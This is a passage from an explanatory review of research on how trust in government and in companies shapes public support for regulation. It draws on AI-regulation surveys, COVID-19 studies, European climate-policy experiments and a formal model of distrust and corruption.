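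Trust in technology companies made little difference either, and if anything its effect was the opposite of that in the American study. In a second model, whose only outcome was whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, those with high trust in companies were somewhat more likely to agree. That doesn't fit the idea that people want regulation because they distrust firms, though people who agree that AI "requires regulation" could still want companies to write the rules themselves.

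The second part of the study addressed this ambiguity with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals with randomly assigned features. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the features were assigned at random, differences in how often people chose proposals with different features show the effect of each feature.

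Aiming for safety instead of innovation had the largest effect, making a proposal 12.5 percentage points more likely to win. Having governments instead of companies write the rules added only 2.9 points, as did making the rules international. People's preference for government over companies depended on how AI was used. It was 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but close to zero in the workplace.

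The averages conceal large differences between countries:

| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over companies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

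Brazilians slightly preferred companies to government, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. In their data, people also generally trusted technology companies more than their government, especially in India and South Africa. However, Brazilians and South Africans leaned towards companies only for AI in the workplace, not in policing or warfare, where private rulemaking would be more unusual.

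Respondents who saw AI as a risk favored safety over innovation considerably more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed much less on whether government or companies should make the rules. People who trusted government more had a stronger preference for it over companies in that role. Trust in companies weakened that preference, but even people who trusted companies slightly preferred government.

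Concern about AI seems to make people want stricter rules without making them much keener for the state to write them. If so, a rise in public fear would not by itself build support for a government agency. But the comparison by trust was exploratory, and the trust questions came after the experiment, so the proposals people had just read could have influenced their answers. The experiment also offered only two kinds of regulator, so people who disliked both still had to pick one. Neither was a panel of independent experts, which Americans preferred in the Navigator poll.

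A study of electronic health records also suggests that trust matters more when the question names a government. Herian, Shank and Abdel-Monem (2012), in *Trust in government and support for governmental regulation*, asked people in Nebraska whether the federal and state governments had a role in encouraging doctors and insurers to use these records. Between 41% and 52% said yes to each of the four questions. For the two federal questions, one more point of trust in the federal government, on a four-point scale, roughly tripled the odds of a yes, which would raise a 40% share to 67%. Trust in the state government had a smaller effect on support for a state role in encouraging doctors, and no significant effect on support for a state role in encouraging insurers.

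These effects are much larger than any in the AI surveys, but I would not rely on them because only 138 of the 1,759 people invited completed the survey, and they were older and better educated than other Nebraskans.

The outcome is also a different one, because these people were judging whether government should promote a technology, not restrict it.

### Why the two AI studies differ

The two studies disagree less about trust in government than they appear to. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate of 0.12 points has a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.28. On the single-question measure, the American results imply a gap of roughly a quarter of a point between people with high and low trust, which is within that range. Both studies are therefore compatible with a small positive effect but not with a large one.

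The surveys also measure different outcomes. People give up nothing by agreeing that AI requires regulation, but slowing AI or banning some of it has obvious drawbacks, and people may need more trust in the government before they accept them.

A German survey suggests that the link between perceived risk and support for regulation depends on how support is measured. In June 2023 the polling firm Forsa telephoned 1,506 people for the German government, and about 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers depend directly on which others. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was linked to people's opinion of the European Union's AI rules, and that opinion was linked to support for legal requirements, but the fear had no direct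 link to that support.

Among people who strongly feared losing control of AI, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of people who strongly rejected that fear. Support for legal requirements was 93% among people who found the rules too lax and 73% among those who found them too strict. Carrying these percentages through the network shows that strong fear raises support for legal requirements only from about 88% to 91%. Fear therefore affected how strict people wanted the rules to be much more than whether they wanted legal requirements at all.

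Cremaschi and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of answers could influence which others, so the network can't prove that fear comes first. The survey also had no question about trust in institutions. Still, the results suggest that a yes-or-no question about rules in principle is a poor way to detect the effects of fear or trust when nine in ten people give the same answer.

The two AI studies also measured trust differently. The American survey asked about governments as part of the AI system and about their power to regulate, while the seven-country survey asked about general confidence in the national government. A person can have little confidence in the government and still believe it could stop a company from building a data center.

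Confidence in the government may mean different things in China and Germany, and when seven countries are pooled, a positive relationship in one could cancel out a negative one in another. Lundgren and Tallberg allowed average support to differ between countries, but they assumed in their main model that trust has the same effect in all of them.

Timing also matters, at least for the American respondents, because the presidency changed hands between the two surveys and the party that had trusted government more became the less trusting of the two. Both studies controlled for left-right ideology, which removes only part of this problem.

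### Whether trust changes the effect of concern

Neither AI study estimated the coefficient d from the equation. Their models give one average effect of perceived risk across all levels of trust. The conjoint comparisons don't estimate d either, because they split people by risk or by trust but not both at once.

The AIMS data are public, so another researcher could test whether trust moderates the relationship between risk and policy preferences. With about 1,100 respondents, the test would probably detect a difference between, say, a risk coefficient of 0.56 among people with high trust and 0.42 among people with low trust, but it could easily miss a smaller one. The seven-country survey could detect much smaller differences.

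The best available test of this kind comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, and its main result goes against the first hypothesis. *Trust in government moderates the association between fear of COVID-19* (Karakulak, Tepe and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers that 12,758 people in 34 countries gave in 2021. People rated how much they feared the disease, how much they trusted their government, and how important it was to take precautions such as wearing a mask or staying at home.

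Fear had a slightly stronger relationship with support for precautions among people who distrusted their government, so d in the equation was negative. Each additional point of fear on a five-point scale was associated with 0.32 more points of support among people with low trust and 0.29 among those with high trust. The difference between countries was larger, with an increase of 0.37 points where trust in government was generally low and 0.26 where it was high.

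Karakulak and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that people who don't expect the government to protect them feel more exposed, so fear gives them a stronger reason to protect themselves. Concern for other people, by contrast, was slightly more strongly related to support for precautions among people who trusted the government (0.14, against 0.12 at low trust), perhaps because they were more confident that their sacrifices would do some good. This difference did not appear in the comparison between countries.

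It is unclear which of these patterns would apply to AI. People can wear masks without government help, but they can't inspect an AI company's models themselves. Distrust might therefore lead frightened people to protect themselves in a pandemic but to resign themselves to the risks of AI. Support for an AI regulator looks more like the second pattern, since it depends on believing that collective action will work. But people who feel unprotected and have no alternative might demand rules even from a government they distrust, as the second hypothesis predicts.

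The differences between individuals were tiny, so they would make little practical difference even if they carried over to AI. The participants were volunteers, two-thirds of them women, with an average age of 27. The study measured how important people thought the precautions were, not whether they would give the government power to enforce them.

Moderating effects also have a poor replication record. In 2000 Siegrist and Cvetkovich reported that trust in authorities was related to perceived risk only when people felt they knew little about a hazard. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, up from 90 students and 25 hazards, and their results contradicted the original. They point out that many studies of such effects have too few participants, so a single positive result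 for AI would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

### Problems with putting every question in one survey

Testing the hypotheses requires asking the same people about risk, trust and policy. But the habit of agreeing with any statement, which may also have affected the British trust data, can make answers about risk and policy rise together even when the two opinions are unrelated.

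The American survey shows signs of this habit of agreeing. Support for government regulation that slows AI averaged 4.90 on the seven-point scale. If people had been perfectly consistent, opposition to the same regulation would have averaged 3.10, but it averaged 3.40, so some people agreed with both statements. On all the questions about risk and bans, agreeing meant more perceived risk or more support. The measure of support for slowing AI included one reversed question, which partly cancels the habit. Perceived risk predicted support for bans better than support for slowing AI, as we would expect if the habit inflated the link between risk and bans. But frightened people may also prefer stronger measures.

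The raw correlation between perceived risk and support was 0.60 or more in the American survey but only 0.11 in the seven-country one. Some of this gap probably comes from the question format, because Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey used a scale that ran from "opportunity" to "risk". People who expect AI to bring both enormous benefits and enormous dangers can't easily express that view on such a scale, and in the German survey about a fifth of people described AI as both. In the seven-country survey, people at the midpoint were the least supportive of regulation, below even those who saw AI mainly as an opportunity. Some of them may have had no opinion and chosen the middle answer throughout.

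Bullock and colleagues checked whether a single factor could account for most of the variation in their data. It accounted for 37%, below the usual warning level of 50%, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out bias from measuring everything in the same survey. Solving that problem would require a measure from outside the survey, such as whether people sign a petition or donate to a campaign for regulation.

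The direction of cause is just as uncertain. Fear of AI may lead people to support a ban, but someone who already wants a ban, perhaps because they dislike technology companies, has a motive to rate the risks as high. Trust and perceived risk can also influence each other. In both AI studies, people with more trust in government saw less risk, with correlations of about −0.3. During the pandemic this relationship was often reversed. *Government Trust and Motivational Factors* cites studies from several countries in which people with more trust in government saw more risk.

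*Government Trust and Motivational Factors on Health Protective Behaviors to Prevent COVID-19* describes a Swiss study in which people with high trust in the government worried more about infection.

This is probably because governments were warning that the virus was dangerous, and people who trusted the government believed them. With AI, people may take the government's permission for a product as a sign that it is safe. If a government they trusted began to warn them about AI, trust could raise perceived risk instead of lowering it, and the correlations from 2023 and 2025 would no longer be reliable.

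## Comparisons between countries: when distrust blocks support and when it raises demand for regulation

A national survey can't show whether concern translates into support more often where institutions are better, because everyone in it lives under the same courts, police and regulators. Comparisons between countries might, and they have produced two findings that seem to conflict. In Europe, worry about climate change is linked to support for climate policy mainly in countries where people trust the courts and the police. But across a wider set of countries, the less people trust one another, the more their governments regulate and the more state control they want, apparently even from officials they think corrupt. Differences in whom people distrust and what a measure would cost them explain much of the conflict, although the evidence for this is indirect.

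### Worry about climate change in 23 countries

For *Who do you trust?*, Kulin and Johansson Sevä used European Social Survey interviews from around 2016 in 23 countries, including Russia and Israel. People rated their worry about climate change on a five-point scale, and their support for three policies (fossil fuel taxes, renewable energy subsidies and a ban on inefficient appliances). They also rated their trust in partial institutions (parliament, politicians and parties) and impartial ones (the legal system and the police).

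Worry had a larger effect on support in countries with more trust in the courts and police. Where that trust was lowest, worried people were hardly more favourable to climate policy than unworried people. Where it was highest, each extra point of worry was associated with a rise of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points on an index combining the three policies. In the equation Support = a + bR + cT + dRT, d is therefore positive when T is a country's average trust in courts and police.

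Average trust in politicians and parliament changed the effect of worry only for fossil fuel taxes, and by less than trust in the courts and police did. Kulin and Johansson Sevä had expected something like this, because people often deal with the institutions that carry out policy but rarely with those that make it. Someone worried about pollution has little reason to back a new rule if they expect officials to let well-connected polluters ignore it.

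People who trusted either type of institution were somewhat more favourable to climate policy, whether or not they were worried, although trust in politicians made no clear difference to support for subsidies. But a country's average trust in its institutions had no clear direct effect on support.

### Why the pattern appears only between countries

Within countries, Kulin and Johansson Sevä found no sign that trust changes the effect of worry. People who trust the police tend to be a little more supportive of climate policy than people in the same country who don't, but an extra point of worry adds about as much support in both groups. This counts against the simplest version of the first hypothesis, in which worried people consider whether they trust the government before deciding whether to back a policy. If people reasoned that way, trust should change the effect of worry within countries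 as well as between them.

People may respond to how well their institutions work, regardless of how much trust they report in surveys. Residents of a country share the same courts, so they would have similar expectations about whether a new law will be enforced. A country's average trust would then be a rough measure of the quality of its institutions. Kulin and Johansson Sevä cite two earlier studies consistent with this explanation, which found that environmental attitudes were more strongly linked to policy preferences in countries with higher-quality impartial institutions. If the explanation is right, a campaign to increase trust would achieve little unless the courts and police also improved.

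The explanation might instead be statistical. One person's answer about trust is noisy, but averaging over many people in a country removes most of the noise. Noise is a particular problem in a test for moderation, because the test multiplies two noisy answers. Suppose that 80% of the variation in each answer is real and that trust and worry are unrelated. Then only 64% of the variation in their product is real (0.8 × 0.8), and the estimate of d shrinks accordingly. The test could therefore miss a modest effect between individuals.

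High-trust countries may also differ in some other way that strengthens the effect of worry. They tend to be richer, so worried people can better afford to act, and their political parties may have argued about climate policy for longer.

It is hard to choose between these explanations with so few countries. Tens of thousands of interviews give a good estimate of the effect of worry in each country, but a test of why that effect varies has only 23 data points. If the correlation between average trust and the effect of worry were 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.81, or from weak to very strong. Kulin and Johansson Sevä report that controls for national income, individualism and trust in other people didn't substantially change their main results. That is reassuring, but northern Europe's rich countries also have high trust, and 23 cases can't separate the effects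 of wealth and trust when the two overlap so much.

They also checked whether the pattern was just a contrast between east and west, since seven of the 23 countries are formerly communist and have less trust. The link between trust and the effect of worry appeared in both eastern and western Europe but was weaker in the east, and they don't draw strong conclusions from so few cases.

Trust in the courts and police is also only a stand-in for trust in the bodies that regulate technology. Kulin and Johansson Sevä acknowledge that the survey had no question about trust in government agencies.

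### Fossil fuel taxes and the studies that found no interaction

Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin reported a similar pattern for fossil fuel taxes in 2019. According to Umeå University, three-quarters of Europeans in their data believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. People were more open to the taxes in Sweden, where political trust is high. In Poland and Spain, where trust is low, even people who believed in climate change did not support them. Political trust also varied much more between countries than climate beliefs did, so it is more likely to explain the differences in support.

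The 2019 study is not independent confirmation, because it has two of the same authors and also uses the European Social Survey in 23 countries. It measured trust only in partial institutions, such as politicians. People who trust politicians also tend to trust the police, so some of the apparent effect of trust in politicians may have come from trust in the courts and police.

Distrust can also produce a gap between concern and support without changing how strongly concern affects support. Fairbrother (2016), in *Trust and Public Support for Environmental Protection in Diverse National Contexts*, analysed a 2010 survey of 45,199 people in 32 countries. Respondents most often rated their concern about the environment 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but most often said they were "very unwilling" to pay much higher taxes to protect it. Political trust had almost no relationship with concern but a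 strong one with willingness to pay these taxes. A difference of one standard deviation in trust was associated with a difference of 0.15 in willingness on the model's scale, compared with 0.22 for concern. Income had a much smaller effect (0.06).

Kulin and Johansson Sevä list this study among those that found no interaction between concern and trust. Distrust seems to have made people less willing to pay whether or not they were concerned. Most people were concerned and few trusted politicians, so this direct effect was enough to leave many concerned people unwilling to pay.

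Most of the other studies that found no clear interaction tested only whether a person's own trust changes the effect of that person's concern, not whether living in a trusting country does. They therefore agree with the 2016 results for individuals but don't test the results for countries. On current evidence, personal trust doesn't noticeably change the effect of environmental concern, while national trust may, though the evidence for that comes largely from one survey on one continent.

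The obstacle to support may be better described as doubt that policies will work than as distrust. Campbell (2022), in *Climate Change (Policy) Skepticism*, points out that people can accept that the climate is changing and still doubt that expensive policies will do anything about it. Campbell argues that a high risk of policy failure in a country weakens the link between concern about climate change and support for fossil fuel taxes.

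### A model in which distrust leads to regulation

Aghion and colleagues found that less trusting countries have more business and labour regulation, which suggests that distrust of enforcers isn't the only thing that affects demand for regulation. They built a model to explain why people would ask for regulation by officials they don't trust.

In the model, a share α of the population is civic and 1 − α is uncivic. Anyone can start a business or do routine work, which has a value of zero and harms nobody. A business earns its owner an amount y, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, so the average is ½. Civic owners do no harm. An uncivic owner's business harms society by an amount e, for example through pollution or dangerous products. Aghion and colleagues assume that e is greater than 1, so the harm always exceeds what the business earns.

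Society then votes on whether to regulate entry into business or leave it open. Under regulation, officials decide who may start a business, but they can't tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. The officials come from the same population, so a share 1 − α of them are uncivic. Civic officials turn everyone away because they fear the harm. Uncivic officials let in anyone who pays a bribe, which civic applicants refuse to do.

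If an official asks for a bribe b, the only uncivic applicants who will pay it are those whose business would earn more than b, and they make up a share 1 − b of all uncivic applicants. The official's expected income is therefore proportional to b(1 − b), which is highest when b is ½. At that price, the more productive half of the uncivic applicants pay and the rest give up.

The vote depends on which option leaves society better off. Without regulation, everyone starts a business, and the total is average earnings minus the harm:

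A = ½ − (1 − α)e

(The original includes a very small bonus for civic owners, which makes no difference here.) With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official and can afford the bribe:

R = (1 − α)² × (3/8 − e/2)

The squared term is the chance that both people are uncivic. The 3/8 is what the more productive half of applicants earn, and e/2 is the harm they do. Bribes cancel out because what one person pays, another receives. Society votes to regulate when A is less than R.

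If every official were honest, regulation would stop all business, and R would be zero. Society would then regulate whenever ½ was less than (1 − α)e, which means whenever the civic share was below 1 − 1/(2e). For e = 2, the threshold is 75%. With officials who take bribes, we have to solve a quadratic equation instead. Writing u for the uncivic share, the condition at e = 2 becomes:

0.625u² − 2u + 0.5 < 0

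This holds when u is above 0.273, so society regulates when the civic share is below about 73%.

| Civic share (e = 2) | No regulation (A) | Regulation by bribable officials (R) | Outcome of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 | No regulation |
| 80% | 0.10 | −0.03 | No regulation |
| 74% | −0.02 | −0.04 | No regulation, although an honest ban would be better |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | Regulation |
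| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 | Regulation |

Corruption lowers the threshold by only two percentage points, because even a corrupt official keeps out the half of uncivic applicants who won't pay a bribe. In the bottom row, everyone is uncivic and every official takes bribes, but regulation still cuts society's loss from 1.50 to 0.63. A complete ban would cut it to zero, so people in that society want more control than they have.

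The model also explains why a country's levels of civic behavior and regulation might persist. People decide whether to be civic according to the society they expect to live in. If they expect no regulation, they are slightly better off being civic. If they expect regulation, an uncivic person can buy their way into business and collect bribes as an official, while a civic person can do neither. The model therefore has two stable outcomes: everyone is civic and nobody wants regulation, or everyone is uncivic and regulation is heavy.

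Three assumptions limit how far the model applies to technology regulators. The model assumes that the harm is so large that banning every business is better than letting uncivic owners operate, and that regulation costs nothing to run. It also uses a single number, α, to describe both entrepreneurs and officials, so it doesn't cover people who trust companies and officials to different degrees.

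### Evidence that distrust goes with demand for control

Aghion and colleagues measured distrust as the share of people in the World Values Survey who said that one can't be too careful in dealing with others, and compared it with the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Across the countries with data, distrust alone accounted for about a third of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps. With controls for income, education and population, their estimate for 57 countries implies that a 10-percentage-point higher share of distrustful people is associated with about 15% more steps.

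Results were similar for distrust of particular groups. A share of people with no confidence at all in civil servants that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 19% more steps. For companies, the figure was about 16%. Countries with less trust in civil servants therefore tend to give them more to do, but this relationship did not hold among poor countries. These figures also don't show that distrust comes first. Long experience with a licensing office that demands bribes would make people distrustful, and in the model itself, regulation increases distrust.

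A country may have more or less regulation than its people want, so Aghion and colleagues looked at demand for regulation separately. In surveys from 1990 and 1996, about 92% of Russians, 78% of Spaniards and 60% of French people thought the government should control wages by law. In English-speaking and Nordic countries, fewer than half did. Distrust again accounted for about a third of the differences between countries.

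They also compared people within the same country, which removes national differences in wealth and history. The table shows how much more strongly distrustful people agreed with two statements, each on a ten-point scale.

| Whom the person distrusts | Competition is harmful | Government should take more responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Other people in general | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Civil servants | +0.08 | +0.03* |
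| Major companies | +0.39 | +0.20 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These differences are small, and the largest is for distrust of companies. The figures for civil servants bear most directly on the claim that people want more government even when they know it is corrupt. People who had no confidence in civil servants supported government responsibility about as much as everyone else, so distrust of officials neither lowered nor raised their support.

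The statements also differ greatly from questions about regulating a dangerous technology. The second, about the government making sure that everyone is provided for, is closer to a question about welfare. Someone could want better pensions but have no opinion about product safety rules.

A 2006 survey of formerly communist countries gave a stronger result. People who distrusted the government were 3.2 percentage points more likely to think that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market one. The figure was 4.0 points for distrust of other people, 5.7 for distrust of banks and 7.8 for distrust of foreign companies. But many of these governments had introduced market reforms, and some respondents may have distrusted them for that reason. In that case, the preference for planning came before the distrust.

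### The transition from socialism

Aghion and colleagues used the collapse of communism to study the reverse effect, of regulation on trust. They treat the communist state as a nearly complete ban on private business in a society with little trust. In their model, lifting the ban moves such a society from a total of zero to corrupt regulation, where the total is −0.63 in the extreme case above. Output should then fall, corruption should rise, and people should demand more control and gradually trust one another less.

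Most of this happened. Output fell at first in all the transition economies, and 81% of households in the 2006 survey said that corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people there who thought that taking a bribe could ever be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more than in the (mostly Western) OECD democracies. Dislike of competition and support for government ownership of business each rose by about half a point more on the ten-point scale, though the ownership result is statistically weaker.

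The evidence on trust is mixed. Distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 points more in the transition economies than in the OECD countries, but distrust of other people, the model's main subject, showed no clear extra rise. Distrust of other people did rise among the young. Compared with people over 65, it grew by 6.2 points more among those aged 16 to 24 in the transition economies than in the OECD. Aghion and colleagues argue that this rules out nostalgia, since older people would feel more of it.

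Many people also lost their jobs and savings in those years, which alone could explain why they came to dislike markets. Aghion and colleagues report that unemployment, growth and inequality explain much less of the change in attitudes than the transition does. But they compared the transition countries with rich democracies that went through nothing similar, so the comparison can't separate the loss of state control from everything else that happened in the 1990s.

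### Replies: it depends on whom people distrust

Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, objected that people who distrust strangers usually distrust officials as well. General distrust should therefore both increase and reduce demand for government intervention, and the net effect should depend on whether people trust officials or companies more.

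They tested this with answers from more than 100,000 people in 37 OECD and European Union countries, in a paper later published in a journal in 2015. Trust in other people, on its own, had no relationship with support for government intervention. Support was related to the difference between a person's confidence in state institutions and in major companies. The table shows what their estimates imply for support on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a person who distrusts others and has equal confidence in state institutions and major companies.

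| | Full confidence in companies, none in the state | Equal confidence in both | Full confidence in the state, none in companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts other people | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Trusts other people | −0.11 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

Distrustful people want more intervention than trusting people in the left-hand column, as Aghion and colleagues argued, but less in the right-hand column. For people with equal confidence in both, general trust makes no difference.

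Confidence in companies had about four times as large an effect on support for intervention as confidence in the state. Going from no confidence to full confidence in companies lowered support by 0.09, which is only about half a standard deviation. The same change in confidence in the state raised support by only 0.02, which may be due to chance.

Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government …*, found the same imbalance across more countries, using a separate analysis for each of 289 national surveys from 113 countries. On average, people with more confidence in companies wanted less regulation, while confidence in government made almost no difference. Czeglédi's explanation is that voters judge companies by their intentions and overlook the ways regulation can fail. If so, distrust of government would have little influence on how much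 regulation they want.

Although the average effect of confidence in government was near zero, the effect was statistically significant in 123 of the 289 surveys, when chance alone would produce about 14. In 57 of these, people who trusted the government more wanted more regulation, and in the other 66 they wanted less. Czeglédi found that neither the quality of regulation nor a country's individualism explained the differences. The ideology of the party in power might explain them, though Czeglédi didn't test this. Supporters of a free-market government may trust it because it regulates little, and the American reversal on AI after the change of president suggests that such loyalties can be strong.

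*Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) used data on up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that people who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention. If distrust pushes some people towards much more state control and others towards much less, its average effect will look small even where its effect on individuals is large.

### A possible reconciliation

The climate and regulation studies deal with distrust of different people. Aghion and colleagues mainly measure distrust of strangers, and their argument concerns firms that might do harm, while Kulin and Johansson Sevä studied trust in those who make and enforce the rules. Respondents were also asked about different kinds of policy. Saying that the government should take more responsibility costs them nothing, but a fuel tax would cost them money. Perhaps distrust of firms and strangers raises demand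 for control, while distrust of enforcers weakens support for measures that cost people money.

A small change to Aghion and colleagues' model shows how both could be true. Let u be the share of entrepreneurs who are uncivic and v the share of officials who take bribes, instead of assuming that the two are equal. The gain from regulating, R − A, is then:

Gain = ue(1 − v/2) + 3uv/8 − ½

| Uncivic entrepreneurs (e = 2) | Gain if all officials are honest | Gain if all officials take bribes |
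|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 0.60 |

Regulation becomes more attractive as more entrepreneurs are uncivic and less attractive as more officials are corrupt. When half of entrepreneurs are uncivic, free regulation is worth having even if every official is corrupt. If running the regulator costs each person 0.3, people would pay for honest officials, who bring a gain of 0.50, but not for corrupt ones, who bring a gain of only 0.19. When 80% of entrepreneurs are uncivic, people would pay 0.3 whether officials are honest or corrupt.

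If people become more concerned, so that the harm e rises by one unit, the gain from regulating rises by u(1 − v/2), which is u with honest officials and half of u with corrupt ones. Trust in officials therefore strengthens the effect of concern, as the first hypothesis holds, and so does distrust of firms. In the least trusting European countries the effect was close to zero, but in the model corrupt officials only halve it, because bribes still keep out half of the harmful businesses. It would fall to zero if corrupt officials let everyone in.

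This shows only that the two findings are logically compatible, but several results suggest that people actually think this way. In Fairbrother's data, political trust predicted willingness to pay higher taxes better than it predicted willingness to pay higher prices. It still predicted willingness to pay higher taxes among people who were equally willing to pay higher prices. Both would cost people money, but only taxes give that money to the government. Distrust may therefore matter most when a measure gives officials something they could misuse.

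Distrust also seems to change what people think a policy will cost. Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) describes a survey of more than 6,000 people in four European countries, in which those with low political trust were more likely to overestimate the costs of climate policies and less likely to accept measures they would pay for themselves, especially taxes. Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025), in *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, report the same research and argue that political trust probably influences how much people expect a policy to cost them overall. If so, distrustful people may reject even a cheap measure because they don't believe its cost will stay low.

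In the 2016 European data, people in countries with more trust in strangers were more favourable to fossil fuel taxes, but in some of Kulin and Johansson Sevä's models they were less favourable to a ban on inefficient appliances. This hints that less trusting countries lean towards bans and away from taxes. Kulin and Johansson Sevä also cite a 2016 study by Niklas Harring, who found that people in countries with lower-quality government liked coercive environmental measures more and rewards less. This is roughly what one would expect if people want polluters stopped but don't want officials to handle the money.

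However, the same data contain the best evidence against the reconciliation. If distrust of enforcers mattered only for costly measures, it would weaken the effect of worry on support for taxes but not for subsidies or bans. Low trust in the courts and police weakened the effect for all three. A likely reason is that a ban is useless if nobody enforces it, however little it costs. The reconciliation therefore seems about right for distrust of politicians, which changed the effect of worry only for taxes, but it understates the importance of distrust of the police and courts.

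The supporting studies also cover different countries and decades and ask different questions, any of which could explain why their results differ. A proper test would ask the same people how much they trust the firms, the politicians and the enforcers, and then vary what the proposed rule would cost them.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey on AI provides a partial test of Pitlik and Kouba's point that relative trust matters. Indians and South Africans trusted technology companies more than their government, and they did not clearly prefer that government write AI rules. In the United States, where many people distrust both, the reconciliation implies that a strict rule should be popular if its costs seem to fall on AI developers. Support should drop if people learn they would have to fund the agency enforcing the rule or give up a product they like.

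## Experiments on political trust and policy support

Experiments can test whether people's support for a rule drops once they learn what it would cost them. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a proposal, so if one group is clearly more supportive than another, the text must be the reason.

Experiments are less informative about the effects of trust, because researchers usually measure trust rather than randomly assign it. They can show that mentioning a cost lowers support more among distrustful people than among trusting people, but not that distrust is the reason, since the two groups also differ in other ways. Researchers could try to change trust by showing a report about corruption to randomly chosen respondents, but the report would probably change other opinions too.

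### A German experiment on climate policy

Daniel Devine, Gerry Stoker and Will Jennings argue that trust makes people more willing to accept costs, uncertain results and government action. They tested this argument with an experiment in *Political trust and climate policy choice*, registering their hypotheses in advance. In October and November 2021, YouGov showed each of 1,558 Germans four pairs of climate proposals and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred.

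The proposals varied at random in seven features. The table shows how often people chose proposals with each feature. A feature that made no difference would score 50%.

| Feature | More popular version | Less popular version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Financing wind and solar farms (55%) | Raising the price of carbon-intensive goods (44%) |
| Tax | Environmental tax, other taxes reduced (55%) | Environmental tax alone (47%) |
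| Public opinion | 60% in favour (54%) | 30% in favour (45%) |
| Source of the proposal | Expert panel (53%) | Government, with opposition in parliament (47%) |
| Timing of higher costs | Sooner (52%) | Later (47%) |
| Complexity | Not very complex (52%) | Very complex (48%) |

The seventh feature, the effect on national income, barely mattered. Only a cost that came with savings on public health scored clearly above 50%.

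Devine and colleagues then compared people who trusted the government in Berlin to do what is right at least most of the time with people who trusted it less often. The two groups made nearly the same choices. Complexity and expert recommendations affected both groups equally. Distrustful people were no more put off by a government proposal than trusting people were.

There were two main exceptions. Distrustful people chose proposals to raise prices 43% of the time, compared with 48% for trusting people, which fits the hypothesis. Trusting people were also less willing to leave higher costs to future generations (45%, compared with 50% for distrustful people).

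The experiment was too small to rule out modest differences. If the two trust groups were about equal in size, a rough calculation suggests the experiment would reliably detect gaps of four to six percentage points but often miss gaps of two or three.

Its format also hides one possible effect of trust completely. Suppose a person's support for a proposal is a + bC + cT + dCT, where C is now the proposal's cost and T is trust. When the person chooses between proposals A and B, the terms a and cT are the same for both and cancel out:

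Support for A − support for B = (b + dT) × (cost of A − cost of B)

The choices therefore provide information about d, the effect of trust on people's sensitivity to cost, but not about c. Distrustful Germans could have disliked every proposal and still produced the same results, because they had to pick one. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on how climate policy should look may disagree on whether to have any.

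### What happened when researchers named the costs

In mid-2021, Fairbrother and colleagues had YouGov ask 6,119 people in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland to rate 16 climate policies from 0 to 6, so people could reject all of them. Most of the policies had several versions, 38 in all, and each person saw one randomly chosen version of each policy. Some versions drew attention to a cost, such as a higher purchase price or the taxes needed to pay for public spending. For the fossil fuel tax, the researchers instead told some people that the government would offset it with cuts elsewhere.

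Naming a policy's cost lowered support by about a third of a point on average. Support fell by at least half a point for most policies, but naming the cost made little or no difference for a ban on fossil-fuelled cars, taxes on polluting imports, farmland set aside for nature or new nuclear power stations. Perhaps people had other objections to some of these policies, or assumed that producers would pay.

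The drop was larger among people with low political trust, measured by nine questions about politicians' honesty and competence. People with high trust liked the costly versions almost as much as those without a stated cost. When the text didn't mention a cost, trust made little difference. In the equation, c is small and d is positive. The pattern held in all four countries, although trust had no clear overall relationship with support in Spain or Poland.

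This is good evidence that cost and distrust interact, but it has weaknesses. The controls included age, sex, education and political views, but apparently not income. If distrustful people are poorer, a higher price would hurt them more, whatever they think of politicians. Some costly versions also described a slightly different policy, so the cost may not account for the whole drop. According to Uppsala University's summary, distrustful people overestimate costs, but the survey didn't ask anyone to estimate a cost, so the researchers only inferred this.

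Three of the nine trust questions did not show the same pattern as the rest. They asked whether politicians are corrupt, are mostly in politics for their own benefit, and take donations that change their priorities. These were the only questions on which agreement meant less trust, so their wording may be responsible, as it may have been in the British data on scepticism about government.

### Why the two climate experiments disagree

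Devine and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. One is that people use trust as a shortcut when they know little about a policy, and a table of seven features gives them enough information to do without it. The other is that political culture matters, since most earlier research came from the United States, where people argue more about the role of government.

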